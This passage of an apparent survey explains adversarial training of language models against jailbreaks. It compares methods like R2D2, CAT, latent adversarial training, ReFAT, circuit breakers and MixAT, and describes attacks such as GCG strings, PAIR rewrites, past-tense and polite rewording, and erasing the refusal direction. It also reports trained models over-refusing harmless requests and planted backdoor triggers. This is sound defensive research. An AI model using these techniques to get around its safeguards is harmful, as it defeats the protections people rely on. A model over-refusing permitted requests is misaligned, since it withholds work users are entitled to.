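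In a small study, people's accuracy on the attacked pictures also levelled off at about 90%. The attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted. So even with images, the assumption that a small change preserves the label is only approximately true, and it fails on pictures that the strongest attacks produce.

### Where text differs from images

Adversarial training for images assumes that the input is continuous, that the gradient shows which way to move it, and that a small change leaves the right answer the same. None of these assumptions fits tokenized requests well.

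An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by 5%, but tokens are discrete, so an attack on text has to swap whole tokens. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding still points in a harmful direction, but a small step that way usually lands between token embeddings, at a point that doesn't correspond to any text. The gradient is therefore only a rough guide to which swaps might help. An attacker who may add any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has $32{,}000^{20}$ strings to choose from, or about $10^{90}$. Attacking text takes thousands of model evaluations, compared with a handful of gradient steps for an image.

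A small edit can also change what the model ought to do. "How do I unlock my phone?" and "How do I unlock her phone?" differ by one word, but a developer may want the model to answer the first and question the second. An attacker can also add 20 meaningless tokens to a harmful request, more than doubling its length, without making it any less harmful. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether the old label still applies. Attacks that append a string avoid this problem because they leave the original request intact, so the developer can still pair it with a refusal.

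The limit on the size of changes also loses its purpose for text. Image researchers imposed it because it is surprising and dangerous when a classifier gives different labels to images that look the same to a person. But Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody inspects the text that goes into a language model, so an attacker has little reason to hide the changes. They propose limiting how much computation the attacker can use instead. The attack they studied used 513,000 model evaluations.

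The aim is therefore different for language models. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the judge of the same name, contrasts an image classifier, which should give the same answer to a picture and its near neighbours, with a language model, which should never produce certain outputs, whatever the input. A developer can search the region around each training picture fairly thoroughly, but the equivalent region for a language model would have to include every possible prompt. The min-max formula still applies, though training on one family of strings no longer supports any claim about the rest.

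Text also lacks an obvious attack for half of the data, the harmless requests. Every training picture has a label that an attacker can try to change, so a classifier that called everything a cat would have a high adversarial loss. In the direct translation to text, the attacker works only on harmful requests, and the correct response is always a refusal, so a model that refused everything would have a very low adversarial loss. Jain and colleagues observe that it isn't clear how to apply a jailbreak to a harmless request, which the model should answer with or without one. Searches for harmless requests that a model refuses, such as EvoRefuse, could supply the missing examples, but the early token-based methods didn't use them.

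### The first failures

Jain and colleagues made the first of these attempts with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. They considered it too expensive to compute new attacks at every step, so they used human-written harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming collection instead. They paired each prompt with one stock refusal and made these prompts 20% of the instruction data. They then measured how often the model complied with plain harmful requests and with the same requests plus an optimised string of 20 tokens:

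| Training | Plain harmful requests answered | Attacked requests answered | Ordinary answers preferred to a reference model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| 20% harmful prompts from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary instructions, then a short stage with 20% harmful prompts | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The training had almost no effect, and two variations were worse. When every training prompt was harmful, the model soon refused everything, including harmless requests. When the researchers also pushed the model away from the harmful answers in the collection, it began repeating words such as "cannot" in reply to most instructions. Even after they reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, the model repeated a single token over and over, so they did not measure its robustness.

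This was a weak test of adversarial training because the harmful prompts were a fixed set, not the result of a search for attacks on this model. It was also a weak test of refusal training, since the model still answered at least 89% of plain harmful requests. Bianchi and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers with a few hundred examples after rewriting similar prompts as instructions and giving each its own safe reply, so the data format may have caused part of the failure. The model's collapse after being pushed away from harmful answers is more instructive, because later methods kept that push and had to control it.

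### R2D2 and its reused attacks

*HarmBench* also describes R2D2, the first method to make a language model substantially more robust by training it on attacks optimized against the model itself. R2D2 finds these attacks with GCG, which adjusts a string of tokens to make a chosen harmful answer more probable. GCG uses the gradient to pick token swaps that might help, tries a number of them on the model, keeps one that works well, and repeats this many times.

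A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre processor. R2D2 makes the search affordable by improving old attacks instead of starting again each time:

1. The program keeps a pool of 180 attacks, each with its own target answer.
2. At each training step, it picks eight attacks at random and runs five rounds of GCG on each, against the model as it now stands.
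3. It updates the model on those eight attacks and on some ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool, so that the attacks don't all become alike.

Over 500 steps, R2D2 uses an attack 4,000 times. Creating each attack from scratch would have taken 20 minutes, or more than 1,300 processor-hours in total. R2D2's entire training took 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors). This saving depends on the model changing only a little between uses of an attack, so that the old string is a good starting point for a new one.

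The model trains on the sum of three losses. If $x$ is an attacked request, $r$ a fixed refusal and $h$ the harmful answer that the attack was aiming for, they are:

- the toward loss, $-\log p(r \mid x)$, which falls as the refusal becomes more probable;
- the away loss, $-\log\big(1 - p(h \mid x)\big)$, which falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable;
- the utility loss, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a retain set of conversations.

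The utility loss is what keeps the model from refusing everything. The other two never involve a harmless request.

R2D2 started from the Mistral 7B base model. GCG succeeded against the finished model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been the most resistant models in the comparison. But averaged over all the attacks in *HarmBench*, both Llama models did slightly better than R2D2. R2D2 improved less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR, which uses readable text. *HarmBench* suggests that training may need to include several kinds of attack.

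GCG's strings are mostly gibberish, which makes them easy to stop in other ways. Jain and colleagues found that a filter that rejects improbable text caught almost all of them, but it also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions. R2D2's largest gain was against GCG, which developers could already have blocked with such a filter if they accepted the false positives, so its gains against readable attacks matter more.

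At first, R2D2 seemed to have lost little usefulness. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, it scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B. But Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests in the chat format that ordinary users would meet. They wrote 40 simple requests, such as asking for a story, with the same grammar as the harmful training requests. They attribute the refusals to R2D2 overfitting to that grammar. Xue and colleagues found the same weakness in ordinary refusal training.

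*HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within six families of language models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This doesn't conflict with Mądry and colleagues' finding that size matters for image classifiers, because their classifiers were trained on attacks and most of these language models were not. The larger obstacle to adversarial training with token attacks is still the computation it requires. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it impractical in many cases, which is why many researchers now perturb embeddings instead.

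### A loss with no floor

The away loss can ruin a model if training pushes it too far. Xhonneux and colleagues use a version that differs from R2D2's. Together with the toward loss, it gives

$$L = -\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(h \mid x)$$

Suppose that under attack, a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer a probability of 0.5. The loss is $1.61 - 0.69 = 0.92$. If training raises the refusal's probability to 0.9 and lowers the harmful answer's to 0.01, the loss becomes $0.11 - 4.61 = -4.50$.

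The loss has no lower bound. Lowering the harmful answer's probability from 0.01 to one in ten billion reduces the loss by a further 18.4, although the model was already very unlikely to give that answer. If the refusal's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.0001 at the same time, the loss rises by only 9.1. The model can therefore lower its total loss by producing nonsense, which is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal. Jain and colleagues used the same kind of unlimited push away from harmful answers, which is probably why their models ended up repeating one token.

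R2D2's away loss can't fall below zero. For the same two sets of probabilities, its toward and away losses add up to 2.30 for the first set and 0.12 for the second. But the away loss's gradient also shrinks as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In the simplified model with two replies, this gradient has size $p$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer, while the version without a floor has a gradient of size $1 - p$. At $p = 0.01$, these are 0.01 and 0.99.

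Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version in their own training and couldn't find a setting that made a model robust and kept it useful. They chose the loss without a floor and added cut-offs. Once the toward or away loss passes a chosen value, further change counts for a thousandth as much. The push stays strong while the harmful answer is still fairly likely, and is nearly removed afterwards. The developer then has to choose good values for the cut-offs and the weight of the retain set.

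### Training on short strings to resist long ones

Longer strings make stronger attacks but take longer to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) concluded that the length of the training strings only needs to grow with the square root of the length of the attacker's strings. To resist strings four times as long, a developer needs to train on strings only twice as long.

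They proved this for a linear transformer, a drastically simplified language model with one layer. The model sees $N$ worked examples of a regression problem, each with an input of $d$ numbers and the correct output, and has to predict the output for a new input. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and shifts the input of each one by up to a fixed distance. If the model trained against $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and meets $M_{\text{test}}$ of them later, its error is at most

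$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2 \, \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term stays constant as long as $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$. Training against $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples makes the model less sensitive by shrinking the weight it gives to all examples by a factor of about $M_{\text{train}}^2$. Squaring the error turns this factor into $M_{\text{train}}^4$, while the damage from the attack grows only with $M_{\text{test}}^2$.

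The theorem's bound doesn't distinguish a model that has learned to resist bad examples from one that has stopped using examples. A model that always predicted zero would be immune to the attack, and its error would also be of order $d$, the size of the first term. Similarly, a defender that refuses everything can satisfy Liu and colleagues' theorem. The theorem discussed here also concerns regression rather than refusal, so the evidence for real models has to come from experiments. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) applies similar theory to attacks on embeddings.

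Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. The theory predicts that attack success depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the string lengths used in the attack and in training. This ratio is about 0.22 when a model trained on 20 tokens faces an attack of 20, and when a model trained on 50 faces an attack of 120. For GCG, the attack success rate rose with the ratio in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20 tokens cut the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

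The pattern was less reliable for other ways of finding strings. For BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was significant in only some of the models. For two other methods, there was mostly no correlation, because training had reduced their success almost to zero in most cases.

The researchers also tried two jailbreaks that don't add a string at all. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction, and PAIR rewrites it. The table shows how often each succeeded, and how long it took to train one of the models, Vicuna-7B:

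| Length of strings in training | DeepInception on Vicuna-7B | PAIR on Vicuna-7B | PAIR on Qwen2.5-7B | Hours to train Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 76% | 84% | 71% | – |
| 5 tokens | 39% | 53% | 20% | 10.2 |
| 10 tokens | 15% | 48% | 17% | 11.3 |
| 20 tokens | 0% | 42% | 25% | 13.8 |
| 30 tokens | 0% | 50% | 19% | 16.0 |
| 40 tokens | 0% | 44% | 24% | 18.2 |
| 50 tokens | 0% | 55% | 26% | 20.4 |

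Keeping the strings short saves some time, but less than the theory might suggest. Training on 50-token strings takes about 50% longer than training on 20-token strings, and even 5-token strings take about ten hours, so most of the time goes to running the search at all, whatever their length.

Training on the shortest strings made PAIR much less successful, but training on longer ones brought no further improvement. Much of the drop in PAIR's success could come from ordinary refusal training rather than from resistance to nonsense strings. Every trained model also learned to refuse a set of harmful requests, and the experiment had no comparison model trained on the same refusals without the strings. The models' answers to ordinary instructions got somewhat worse. The researchers didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it's unclear whether the models also began to over-refuse.

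## Perturbing embeddings and internal activations

R2D2 spends nearly all of its computation searching for tokens. A developer can skip that search by letting the adversary change the embeddings or activations that the model computes from a request, instead of the words in it. These values are continuous, so the adversary can adjust them by following the gradient, and projected gradient descent, the attack that Mądry and colleagues used on images, works almost unchanged. But the altered values usually don't correspond to any text a user could type, so training on them is useful only if it also makes the model better at resisting attacks written as text.

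Researchers first perturbed embeddings to make models more accurate on ordinary text, and this early work did not deal with refusals. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) trained BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that mostly classify text, while shifting the word embeddings in directions that increased the error. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT and from 88.5 to 88.8 for a larger RoBERTa. A related method, SMART, used such perturbations to make a model's output change more smoothly as its embeddings change.

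### CAT and CAPO

CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, comes from Xhonneux and colleagues. Each example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, which is always the same short apology. If the request's tokens have embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_n$, the adversary may replace them with

$$e_1 + \delta_1,\ \ldots,\ e_n + \delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

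where $\|\delta_i\|_2$ is the length of a shift. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the limit $\varepsilon$ was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding. That is a small change, but an embedding in such a model typically has 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token request gives the adversary 40,960 numbers to adjust. Many tiny changes add up, as they do with pixels.

The adversary finds the shifts in ten steps of the form

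$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p(h \mid x + \delta^t)\big)$$

and keeps each one within the limit. The usual attack on an image raises the classifier's error in whatever way it can. This attack has a target, because it raises the probability of one particular harmful answer.

The model then trains on the same three kinds of loss as R2D2. The toward and away losses apply to the perturbed request. The away loss is the version without a floor, and the cut-offs limit it. The third loss is ordinary fine-tuning on a retain set, with seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

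CAPO uses the same perturbations but needs no retain set. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original:

$$G = \log \frac{p(r \mid x + \delta)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(h \mid x + \delta)}{p_0(h \mid x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's probability without the perturbation, and $G$ is how much more likely the refusal has become relative to the harmful answer. Training minimises $\left(G - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $G = 2$.

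Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.001. Under attack, the model in training gives them 0.2 and 0.5, so $G = -7.72$ and the loss is 94.5. Training can bring the loss to zero by restoring the refusal to 0.9 and lowering the harmful answer to about 0.00014. Lowering the harmful answer further would raise the loss again, so CAPO avoids pushing its probability down indefinitely, which ruined some of the earlier models.

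### What the cheaper attack buys

CAT and CAPO each use ten forward and ten backward passes to attack one example, while R2D2 uses 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward ones. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and CAPO and 1,568 seconds with R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 uses 299 times as many passes as CAPO over a whole training run, and their totals imply that it uses about 708 times as many as CAT.

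The reduction in processor time is smaller. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on a later method, reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model with CAT takes about 13 processor-hours, roughly a tenth of the 128 for R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. On Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 75% to 5% and PAIR's from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral's own chat model, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. After CAPO training, GCG, PAIR and a third attack never succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. A prompt containing 64 examples of compliance still worked on that model 17.5% of the time, down from 85%.

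The perturbations produced the gains. Without them, CAPO changed GCG's success by only one request out of 40, lowering it for one model and raising it for another. One large step worked about as well as ten small ones for Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, and would further reduce the compute needed for training.

The trained models lost some usefulness. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench fell from 7.28 to 5.51, slightly below R2D2's 5.74. Zephyr still answered almost all of the 40 simple harmless requests that had exposed R2D2's overfitting, while R2D2 answered 42.5%. Phi-3-mini answered 65% of them after CAT and 90% after CAPO.

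Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the first can be used as a proxy for the second. The evidence is weak for such a broad claim. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would give with only four models, and all of them were versions of the same small Gemma model trained with different settings.

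### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper, from the embeddings to the activations at a later layer. If $f$ stands for the layers up to that point and $g$ for the rest, then Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

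where $y_i$ is the desired reply. This adversary is untargeted. It makes the desired reply less likely and doesn't aim for any particular bad one, so the developer needs no examples of the failure.

Casper and colleagues tried to fix undiscovered failures. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text and planted eight trigger words, each of which made the model reply with nonsense. They then trained it on desirable text alone while perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32. On one of two data sets, the model forgot the undesirable text more thoroughly than with embedding perturbations, for the same loss of ability on harmless text. On the other, the two methods did about equally well.

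Perturbing activations removed the planted triggers better on one data set and worse on the other, and in some configurations training made a trigger more entrenched. The results also depended heavily on the choice of layer. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their experiments provide little direct evidence about refusals.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted adversary, as CAT does. The adversary perturbs the activations at four layers at once to make a specific harmful answer more likely, and the model learns to refuse despite the perturbation. Only the activations at the request's tokens are changed, because the adversary's target reply differs from the model's.

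The full method also perturbs the embeddings. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers compared it with refusal training on the same kind of data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Attack | Before training | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
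| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The perturbations helped against every attack that still worked after refusal training. They mattered most against PAIR, to which refusal training alone had made the model slightly more vulnerable. They also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones. The full method perturbs both embeddings and activations, and the table doesn't separate their effects. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an untargeted adversary, which did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

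On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor-hours. CAT's figures show the same kind of gap.

### Removing the refusal direction

Both targeted methods search for a new perturbation for every example. Yu and colleagues avoid this search. Different jailbreaks cause a common shift along the refusal direction, and when Yu and colleagues undid that shift, almost all of the jailbreaks stopped working. This suggests that a developer can imitate jailbreaks by erasing the direction.

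Their method, ReFAT, replaces a harmful request's activations $h$ at every layer with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is that layer's refusal direction scaled to length one. The score $h' \cdot \hat v$ is then zero for every harmful request, so the model has to recognise the harm from whatever other information remains. ReFAT does this for a random share of the harmful examples and trains the model to refuse them all. Training changes the model's activations, so every four steps the program recomputes the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. In normal use, the trained model runs without any of these changes.

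Yu and colleagues argue that erasing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could choose. They compared it with 99 random directions of the same length, and in the last few layers it was close to the most damaging. This is weak evidence, because a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions usually has little to do with refusal. An adversary that follows the gradient might find a more damaging perturbation.

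Results for Llama-3-8B give a better idea of how the methods compare. The attack columns show how often harmful requests succeeded, including when an attacker with access to the model erased the refusal direction:

| Training | Passes per example, forward and backward | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction erased | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
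| Refusal training | 1 and 1 | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| R2D2 | 2,566 and 6 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| CAT | 11 and 11 | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| Targeted latent training | 11 and 11 | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| ReFAT | 1.5 and 1 | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |

ReFAT did best against PAIR and needed far less compute than the other adversarial methods. Its large lead in the column for erasing the direction is unsurprising, because it trains the model with that direction erased. The comparison with latent training is inexact, because Yu and colleagues used the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released instead of retraining it on their own data. ReFAT also had an advantage on XSTest, because its training data included 150 other questions from that benchmark.

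Some GCG strings still worked on the trained model by getting it to reply in Italian or very informal English, in which it helped with requests it would otherwise refuse. ReFAT computed its direction from standard English instructions. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in languages with little training text also sit lower along such a direction, so computing the direction from more varied text might help.

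### Many directions at once

Erasing one direction mostly teaches the model to resist one kind of failure, simple compliance. Real jailbreaks also get a model to answer in character, in code or in another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, therefore train against 64 directions at a time, without specifying a harmful answer as the adversary's target.

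The adversary adds each direction $v_k$ to the activations at layer 10 and measures the resulting change in the activations at layer 20. Averaging this change over eight harmful requests gives a vector $c_k$. The adversary then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix with columns $c_1, \ldots, c_{64}$. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far its columns extend along orthogonal directions.

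An example with two columns of length 1 shows why this produces variety. If the columns are identical, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the norm is 1.41. If they are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. The adversary therefore increases the norm by making the movements large and different from one another. Averaging over several requests also favors directions that have the same effect on all of them.

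The model normally refuses these requests, so a large change in its behaviour will often be a change towards answering, even though nothing in this objective refers to harm. In one run, random directions produced harmful replies 17% of the time, and nine steps of optimisation raised this to 67%. Different directions produced role play, code and replies in other languages.

The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all 64 directions. Harmless requests get the same perturbations, and training keeps the replies to them close to the original model's. Otherwise, the model could learn to refuse whenever its activations are perturbed.

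The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The attack columns contain average StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 100, not success rates. TAP resembles PAIR, and CodeChameleon disguises a request as a coding task.

| Training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| Targeted latent training | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
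| ReFAT | 6.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 16.7% |
| Target-free training | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

The biggest difference is on CodeChameleon, where the older methods achieved very little. Target-free training still increased over-refusal, even though other OR-Bench questions were in the training data. On Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate rose from 10% to 19.5%, compared with 38.4% for targeted latent training. On Mistral 7B, ReFAT over-refused slightly less than target-free training.

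The improvement seems to come from variety. In a controlled comparison, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 worked as well as training on all of them, and both worked better than training on a single targeted direction. Yun and colleagues had found that rewarding attacks for varied wording hardly made them better training data. Chen and colleagues reward variety in what happens inside the model, which may be more useful than variety in the text. Finding all 64 directions together takes little more time than finding one, but about 64 times as much memory for activations.

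### Circuit breakers

A developer can also train on activations without an adversary. Circuit breaking, the method from which X-Boundary takes its erase loss, moves the activations for harmful answers away from their original values so that the model can't continue writing those answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that this should work against any attack, because the model has to represent a harmful answer in order to write it, however the jailbreak disguises the request.

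This method requires activations from harmful answers, which a model with good refusal training seldom produces. Zou and colleagues therefore delete the harmful request from many training examples and keep only the answer, so the model has no request to refuse. Training starts with all the weight on changing these activations and ends with equal weight on changing them and keeping ordinary activations unchanged.

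Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate over nine attacks and plain requests from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B, compared with 31.7% for R2D2. PAIR succeeded 23.3% of the time against circuit breakers and 59.9% against R2D2, though R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack used in its training. For Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reduced the average from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1%.

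The protection depends on which harmful answers are in the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model did best on its own category and worse on less similar ones. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on ordinary users' requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The retain set already contained XSTest, so that benchmark couldn't reveal over-refusal. Lu, Liu and colleagues later tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and found far more over-refusal.

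Zou and colleagues also attacked the embeddings directly, with a success rate of 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with stronger embedding attacks, but cautions that this may not carry over to attacks that use text.

### Will it carry over to text?

CAT's resistance to GCG has to come from the model generalising beyond the region of embeddings it trained on. A model that refuses everywhere in that region refuses every text in it, but swapping even one word of a request for an unrelated one usually takes the request outside the region. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, which is 28 times CAT's 5% limit. CAT's perturbations also leave the number of tokens unchanged, so they never include a request with a string added to the end, as GCG does.

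A better argument applies to the later layers, where a model that understands two wordings of the same request will represent much of their meaning in similar ways, even if the wordings share no tokens. A small perturbation of those activations can then stand in for many different texts. Yu and colleagues found some evidence for this, since quite different jailbreaks moved activations in a similar direction.

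However, *MIXAT* points out that most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text. Similarly, Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't produce every possible set of internal activations. They see this as an advantage, because an adversary with more freedom than any user may trigger failures that nobody has found a prompt for. The disadvantage is that training may spend effort defending against states that will never occur, and make the model refuse harmless requests as a result.

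Many real texts lie far from every training request. For example, a jailbreak may place a one-line question inside a page of fiction, but a perturbation of that question stays close to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even with 64 directions they explore only the neighbourhood of each request, and they suspect that real jailbreaks follow more complicated paths.

Perturbation training has reduced GCG's success in nearly every test. Its effect on rewritten requests is large in some tests and almost absent in others, such as those using PAIR on Mistral. A 2026 comparison of these methods focuses on ordinary wordings of harmful requests.

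### MixAT

If perturbations explore only the area around a request, a developer can choose better places to start. MixAT first rewrites the harmful request $x$ as a persuasive jailbreak $x'$ and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewrite. Its perturbation set is

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

where $R(x)$ contains rewrites that use any of 40 strategies, an attack known as PAP. Half of the training batches use these rewrites and half use the plain requests, always with perturbations. The losses are the same as CAT's.

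*MIXAT* tests each ingredient on Llama-3-8B, again with 40 harmful requests. In the fourth row of the table, some batches contain rewrites and others contain perturbed plain requests, but the two are never combined:

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 98.0% |
| Rewrites only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 84.4% |
| CAT | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 48.4% |
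| Rewrites and perturbations, separately | 10.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG strings | 0.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 47.6% |

Rewrites alone protected the model against readable attacks but not against GCG, while CAT protected it against GCG but not against readable attacks. Perturbing the rewrites worked much better against PAIR than using rewrites and perturbations separately, even though the training did not include PAIR. With only 40 requests, small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between 2.5% and 25% is more meaningful because it is one success versus ten.

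Fresh attacks mattered for MixAT too. Generating all the attacks in advance against the original model raised the share of requests that at least one attack could break from 25% to 52.5%. A language model writes MixAT's rewrites for less than a dollar per run. Training Zephyr took about 8 processor-hours, fewer than with CAT because MixAT trained for fewer steps. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training made it take nearly eight times as long on the same hardware.

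MixAT causes severe over-refusal. Llama-3-8B answered 98% of safe XSTest questions before MixAT and 40% afterwards, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. CAT, which perturbs plain requests, had a similar effect, lowering Llama to 48.4%. Yu and colleagues had measured 96.6% for CAT on the same base model, but their training data included XSTest questions, which may explain much of the difference. If so, perturbation training needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as much as ordinary refusal training does.

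A developer can reduce the effect after training. MixAT leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a separate update to add to them, so the developer can multiply that update by any factor. On Zephyr, factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss on tests of usefulness, while factors above 1 made the model refuse much more.

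## Covering the ordinary wordings of harmful requests

R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training all start from a fixed list of harmful requests and search for damaging changes to each one. A model can learn to resist those changes and still answer the same request in an ordinary wording that the list doesn't contain.

### The grammar shortcut

Xhonneux and colleagues attribute R2D2's over-refusal to the grammar of plain commands, and avoiding that grammar could also get harmful requests answered. In chat, the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a blunt demand for bomb-making instructions but answered the polite version. R2D2's search could not expose this reliance on grammar because the tokens GCG adds don't change how the request itself is worded.

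Standard knowledge tests also fail to detect refusals of harmless questions, because researchers usually run them without the chat format. With the chat format, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, a CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

Xhonneux and colleagues reworded their harmful test requests politely, and R2D2 gave harmful answers to 12.5% of them. GCG never succeeded against R2D2 in the same experiments. The failure on polite requests was therefore less general than the chat examples suggest, though the judge missed some harmful answers. The CAT-trained Zephyr answered none of the polite requests, and a CAT-trained Mistral answered 15%.

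Changing the tense of requests weakened refusals far more. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded harmful requests in the past tense and allowed 20 attempts per request. R2D2's rate of harmful answers rose from 23% to 98% according to one judge and from 21% to 56% according to another.

They also tried to fix the weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it to refuse such rewordings. When these refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack's success rate on new requests fell from 74% to 24%, while the model's refusal rate on harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. A developer can train a model to resist a rewording this way once somebody has found it, but there are many other ways to phrase a request.

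### Two sources of error

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain these failures by separating two errors. Ideally, a developer would minimise

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,h)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,\, h)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the distribution of harmful answers $h$, and of the requests $x$ that lead to them, in natural language. In practice the developer has a short list of requests instead of $q$, and the first error comes from how little of $q$ the list covers. The second comes from the search for $\delta$, which may miss the worst change to a request. Research on adversarial training for language models had concentrated on the second error. But if people phrase a request in 100 common ways and the list contains one of them, even a perfect search around that one may leave the other 99 untouched.

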